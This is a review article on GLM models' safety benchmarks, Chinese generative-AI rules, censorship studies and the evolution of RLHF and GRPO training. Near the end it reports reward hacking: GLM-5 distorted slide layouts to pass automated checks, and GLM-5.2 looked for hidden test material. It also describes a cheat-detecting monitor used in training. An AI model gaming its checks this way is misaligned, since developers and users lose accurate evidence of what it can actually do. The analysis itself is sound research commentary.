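A model can answer a question about bias incorrectly without being prejudiced. Zhang and colleagues examined GPT-4's mistakes in this category and found that it sometimes misunderstood a phrase or a news event, and sometimes labelled a factual description of discrimination as discriminatory. The GLM-4 team published no similar analysis.

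The comparison with ChatGLM2 is also disappointing. The GPT-4 (0613) scores are identical in the two papers, which suggests that both used the same questions and format, with five solved examples before each question. If so, GLM-4 answered only about nine more questions correctly than ChatGLM2 had in 2023. It scored higher on ethics and offensiveness but lower on mental health, illegal activities and privacy. The later safety work may have changed the model in ways that SafetyBench can't measure, since the benchmark has no adversarial prompts of the kind a red team uses.

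Picking the safe option in a quiz is also different from giving a safe answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the connection with 70 difficult Chinese questions and six models, none of them from the GLM family. One question listed ways to keep food from drying out in a microwave and asked which were safe. The researchers turned it into an open request for advice, then judged the safety of the models' replies themselves. Models that did better on the multiple-choice questions also tended to give more safe replies, with a correlation of 0.91. But the weakest model chose the right option 23% of the time and gave safe replies to 76% of the open requests, probably because a model can avoid the dangerous options when it chooses its own advice. SafetyBench can therefore help rank models that are far apart, but GLM-4's 87.2% is not an estimate of how often it behaves safely.

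The GLM-4 report includes no SafetyBench scores for GLM-4-9B, the version anyone can download. It also includes no safety test of GLM-4 All Tools, whose mistakes could go beyond a bad answer because it can browse the web and run code.

### Sensitive questions and Chinese rules

Zhang and colleagues excluded the questions most likely to reveal a model's political values before GLM-4 was tested. They adapted their categories from an earlier Chinese scheme but left out "Sensitive Topics" because the right answers on political issues might differ between Chinese and English contexts. They also removed individual questions whose answers might vary by culture. For the filtered Chinese version, they then cut questions with highly sensitive keywords, since most Chinese companies' services block such questions before the model can answer.

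This last step makes comparisons fairer. A blocked question shows how strict a company's filter is but not what the model would have answered, so counting it as an error would penalise the model for the filter. But a multiple-choice test with one correct option is already best suited to questions people broadly agree on, such as whether to leave a child alone near a fire. Removing the sensitive questions takes out many of the remaining cases where a government, a company and its users might want different answers. GLM-4's score therefore doesn't show whether it would describe a protest accurately, repeat the official position or refuse to discuss it.

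Chinese regulation covers such content. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, as the Library of Congress article *China* (2023) explains. Article 4, which Pan and Xu (2026) quote in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, and protects people's privacy, reputation and health. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment before launch. Since 1 November 2025, a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has added detailed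 requirements. Providers must filter all training data, using methods such as keywords and classifiers, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from subversion to age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. Models must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. To check for excessive refusals, the standard's guidance calls for at least 500 questions that a model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

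Zeng and colleagues do not link their filtering to any of these rules. Compliance is a plausible motive, because the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, five months before GLM-4 launched. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a forerunner of the current standard, came out in February 2024, before the report. But the team may have wanted to remove pornography or abuse regardless of the law, and outsiders can't tell how much of the filtering was political without the keyword list. The 2025 standard came too late to have shaped the model in the report.

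### Political questions put to an earlier ChatGLM

The closest independent evidence concerns a version of ChatGLM that is older than GLM-4 and dates from before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu asked nine models from China and elsewhere, including this one, 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

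When asked in Chinese, ChatGLM refused about 10% of the time. One typical response was that, as an AI assistant, it could only provide objective information. Among the other Chinese models, Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32% of the time, DeepSeek about 36% and BaiChuan 60%. Models from outside China refused at most 2.8% of the time. The researchers also counted responses that missed the key facts altogether. A response about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist who was arrested. ChatGLM failed in this way 8.32% of the time, within the non-Chinese models' range of 6% to 10%.

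ChatGLM's low refusal rate fits the idea that the 2023 rules made later Chinese models more cautious, but it is only one model. Pan and Xu warn that their study can't establish cause, and suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain the result. GLM-4 came out after the rules took effect and was trained differently, so its refusal rate could be considerably higher. The 145 questions are public, so anyone could test GLM-4-9B with them on their own computer, without the company's online filters.

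## From human feedback to reasoning and agent training in later GLM models

The ChatGLM-RLHF paper left open whether Zhipu could get much better results by scaling up RLHF. Eight months later, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) reported in *Does RLHF Scale?* that the returns from doing so shrink quickly, whereas in pre-training, larger models and more data bring fairly predictable gains.

They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, and used GLM-4-9B for most of the experiments. About 40% of the data was open-ended chat, and maths and code made up 30% each. A single reward model covered all three. For chat, it learned from pairs of responses, as in ChatGLM-RLHF. For maths and code, it learned to predict whether a response was correct, so those rewards were also estimates that could be wrong.

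### Diminishing returns from RLHF

Larger policy models gained less from RLHF. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for the 200-billion one. The gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the decline wasn't just due to a small reward model judging a larger policy. But larger models presumably start from higher scores and so have less room to improve, and the paper doesn't separate this effect from a weakness in RLHF.

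The first few extra responses sampled per prompt helped most. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the 9-billion-parameter policy's average on five tests from 50.7 to 53.5 when it sampled four responses per prompt. Sampling sixteen added another 0.1. Adding more prompts also helped little. The team collected over 200,000 prompts, and the reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on maths and coding tests levelled off early.

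The results on AlignBench were worse. The researchers left out its maths and reasoning questions to measure general preferences. On the remaining questions, policies trained with the 9-billion-parameter reward model clearly beat those trained with the 32-billion-parameter one. Sampling sixteen responses per prompt caused a marked drop. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model fitted the noise in the human labels, which is plausible because a larger network can memorise more of the annotators' inconsistent choices.

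They also think reward-model error is the most likely cause of the poor scaling overall. If the scores are partly wrong, extra training teaches the policy more of the mistakes, which would explain why rewards kept rising after test results had stopped improving. But in a separate best-of-N check, the policy wrote N responses and the reward model picked one, and the picks improved much more with N than the PPO-trained policies did. The reward model therefore can't have been very bad at judging reasoning, since it could recognise good answers that PPO didn't teach the policy to produce. For this reason, the paper also mentions the training algorithm as a possible cause.

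Both explanations could be true. Picking from a handful of ordinary responses is easier for a reward model than staying accurate over thousands of updates that all push the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Training the same policies with an answer key instead of the reward model would have helped to test this, but the study didn't include that experiment.

### GRPO

The same study compared PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek had introduced earlier in 2024. GRPO drops PPO's critic and compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. The advantage of response i is

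Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once. The correct response gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

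Unlike the single reference response in ChatGLM-RLHF, this baseline keeps up with the policy, because the policy writes a new group each time.

With the larger reward model and sixteen responses per prompt, GRPO and PPO scored almost the same on the five tests, averaging 53.9 and 53.6. GRPO better preserved general knowledge, but it drifted further from the SFT model and lengthened responses more. It was also less stable, so the team had to shrink its negative rewards. Because the team had also adjusted PPO's rewards by the group average, the experiment mostly tested the value of PPO's critic, which added little on these tasks.

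### Rewards for correct answers

For maths and code, developers can often do without learned scores. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Longer or more confident answers don't score higher, and nobody has to collect human comparisons. But this only works where there is something to check against, and a correct answer reached through bad reasoning still scores 1.

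Hou's 2025 research moved in this direction. *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned models on worked solutions that included mistakes and their corrections, then applied reinforcement learning with up to 64 deliberately varied responses to each problem. The reward could be either a reward model's score or correctness. On AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B from 24.9% to 50.6%. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which lists its four equal first authors alphabetically, used only correctness as the reward. It started with a few responses, added branches where the model was least certain of the next token, and credited each step according to how many of its branches ended in a correct answer. This gave feedback on individual steps without a separate reward model. On six maths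 and coding tests, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5% with TreeRL and 41.6% with ordinary sampling. Both methods generated a similar amount of text, although TreeRL used more computation to update the model.

In the pessimistic 2024 result, the benefit of extra responses had mostly run out at four, but *T1* continued to improve up to 64, so the early plateau wasn't a general limit on reinforcement learning. However, *T1* also changed the starting data and the sampling, and it loosened the KL penalty by letting the reference model follow the policy, so the improvement can't be attributed to better rewards alone.

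### GLM-4.5

Zhipu's main models changed in a similar way. The report *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a 355-billion-parameter model built for reasoning, coding and agent tasks, which take many steps and use tools such as a web browser. The team first trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. They then distilled the experts into a single model by fine-tuning it on millions of samples the experts had generated.

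The reasoning stage used GRPO with no KL term. To avoid groups with identical rewards, the team moved from moderately hard problems to very hard ones, which the model had failed eight times out of eight but solved at least once in 512 attempts. For agent tasks, they rewarded web searches that ended in the right answer and code that passed its tests.

The team still used human preferences in what it calls general reinforcement learning. Annotators compared responses on instruction following, safety, factual correctness and other criteria, and the team trained a reward model on their choices, much as in ChatGLM-RLHF. It combined the reward model's scores with those of AI judges, which used different rubrics depending on whether a prompt had an objectively correct answer. This part of the training used a balanced set of only about 5,000 prompts.

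RLHF was meant to reduce language mixing in GLM-4, but it was still among the faults the team wanted to fix. Such faults now often affected fewer than 1% of outputs, too few for ordinary training to penalise efficiently. The team therefore collected prompts that were especially likely to trigger language mixing, repetition or bad formatting, and trained on those.

### GLM-5

*GLM-5* (February 2026), the report on a model with 744 billion parameters, describes a longer training sequence. After SFT, the model goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general conversation. The last stage is a round of distillation to recover skills the model lost in earlier stages.

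The reasoning stage covers maths, science, code and problems that require tools. Its training method builds on GRPO. The model generates 32 responses to each problem, and judge models or automatic checks mark each one right or wrong. The team removed the KL penalty, and the only reason given in the report is faster improvement. In ChatGLM-RLHF, the penalty kept the policy near text that the reward model could score reliably. That reason largely disappears here, because a check against a known answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy's style changes. The report doesn't specify whether the general stage, where rewards are less certain, has a KL penalty.

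In the agent stage, the model trains on command-line tasks, web-search tasks, and more than 10,000 software environments built from real programming problems. Some attempts take far longer than others, so the team runs generation and training on separate processors. Training can then continue while slow attempts finish.

The general stage aims at correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on particular tasks such as writing or translation. It mixes three kinds of reward:

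- fixed rules, which are precise but can only check what a rule can express;
- outcome reward models, which give steady scores but are easier to exploit through superficial patterns;
- generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate a response and are harder to exploit, but whose scores vary more.

The outcome reward model is the most similar to the one in ChatGLM-RLHF. The GLM-5 report doesn't specify how much of its training data comes from human comparisons.

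People have a clearer role as writers. GLM-5's developers brought in expert human responses as "stylistic and qualitative anchors", because models trained only on model-written text drift towards a verbose, formulaic style. The team returned to human writers mainly for their style, although one argument for RLHF in 2024 had been that few people could write better answers than the model. The report doesn't give the number of these responses or explain exactly how they are used in training.

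### Two remedies for forgetting

ChatGLM-RLHF guarded against forgetting with an added SFT loss during reinforcement learning, whereas GLM-5's team repairs the damage at the end. They take saved copies of the model from earlier stages as teachers and draw prompts from the data on which each teacher trained. The current model writes a response, and each token in it has the advantage

A = log(π_teacher / π)

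where π_teacher and π are the probabilities that the teacher and the current model give to the token. If the teacher gives it 0.6 and the current model 0.2, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher considers the token less likely than the model does, the advantage is negative.

The newer method needs no written examples and can restore the model's skill in a whole field, whereas the SFT loss protects only the behaviours that engineers have noticed and collected examples for. The newer method also corrects the text that the model itself produces. However, a teacher model passes on its own faults, and people can write better examples than any an earlier version of the model would produce.

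The formula is also close to the KL penalty that the reasoning stage left out, because the advantage, averaged over the model's own responses, is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. GLM-5's developers thus don't penalize the model for drifting while it learns to reason, then train it to be closer to a teacher that already has the skill. They report no scores from before and after this step, so it is unclear how much the model had forgotten or how much it recovered.

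### Safety tests and credit

The GLM-4.5 team reported an overall score of 89.9% on SafetyBench, a safety test, close to GPT-4.1's 89.7% and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90.5%. GLM-4 had scored 87.2% on a filtered Chinese version, but the two GLM scores are only loosely comparable because the GLM-4.5 team didn't specify which version it used. Unfairness and bias was again the weakest category, at 77.4%, but this time the team acknowledged the weakness and called it a continuing focus. The report includes no results on harmful requests or unsafe actions by agents.

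The *GLM-5* report includes no safety evaluation, and harmlessness isn't among the stated aims of its general stage. The team may well have done unpublished safety work, but the omission matters more than it would have in 2024 because GLM-5 can run commands and work on long tasks with little supervision. The report includes CyberGym, which measures how well agents handle real software vulnerabilities. GLM-5 scored 43.2, up from 23.5 for its predecessor GLM-4.7, and the team presents this purely as progress in coding.

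Hou's position became more prominent in these reports. GLM-4.5 lists him as one of four tech leads, and GLM-5 as one of seven. Neither report describes each lead's responsibilities or cites any of Hou's papers, including ChatGLM-RLHF. Both cite the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO. The evidence for his role after 2024 is therefore his listing as a tech lead, whereas the GLM-4 team cited his method but gave him no special credit for the model.

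### GLM-5.2 and later versions

For GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, the developers returned to PPO with a critic, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The model is meant for programming jobs that can take hours and thousands of steps. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task to evaluate any of them, which is slow and expensive when each attempt is that long. With a critic, PPO can evaluate each attempt by itself. This is consistent with the near tie in *Does RLHF Scale?*, because the models there only had to answer maths, science and coding questions.

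Checkable rewards can also be gamed. When GLM-5's developers trained it to make presentation slides and scored the layout automatically, the model sometimes cut off long text or distorted the spacing to satisfy the measurements. A pass-or-fail coding test is hard to fool with style, but an agent with access to files and the internet has other ways to pass it. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2 sometimes looked for existing solutions or hidden test material instead of solving the problem, and did so more often than its predecessor, GLM-5.1.

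The developers' countermeasure uses a set of rules to flag suspicious actions, then a language model to judge whether each one was an attempt to cheat. If so, the system blocks the action, returns a dummy result and lets the model continue the task. Ending the task each time would have made training less stable. The Decoder calls the disclosure unusually candid, and it is more informative about misbehaviour in training than anything in the GLM-4 report. But the judge can make mistakes, and blocking an action in training doesn't establish that the model will avoid similar shortcuts once people use it.

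GLM-5.3 kept the same basic recipe but used a larger and more varied set of environments, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI. The recipe includes single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), which trains on attempts one at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch. SiliconANGLE reports that AI agents built practice environments modelled on real software projects, and that another agent checked that the exercises were solvable. Z.ai attributed every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, according to Constellation Research. The gains included cybersecurity skills, and the company delayed the release of the downloadable model because of the risk.

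Hou's part in this later work is harder to establish. Z.ai's GitHub page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists him as the third author of the GLM-5 report but has no separate contributor list for GLM-5.2. This is not enough to credit him with SAO, the return to PPO, the measures against cheating, or any part of GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.4.
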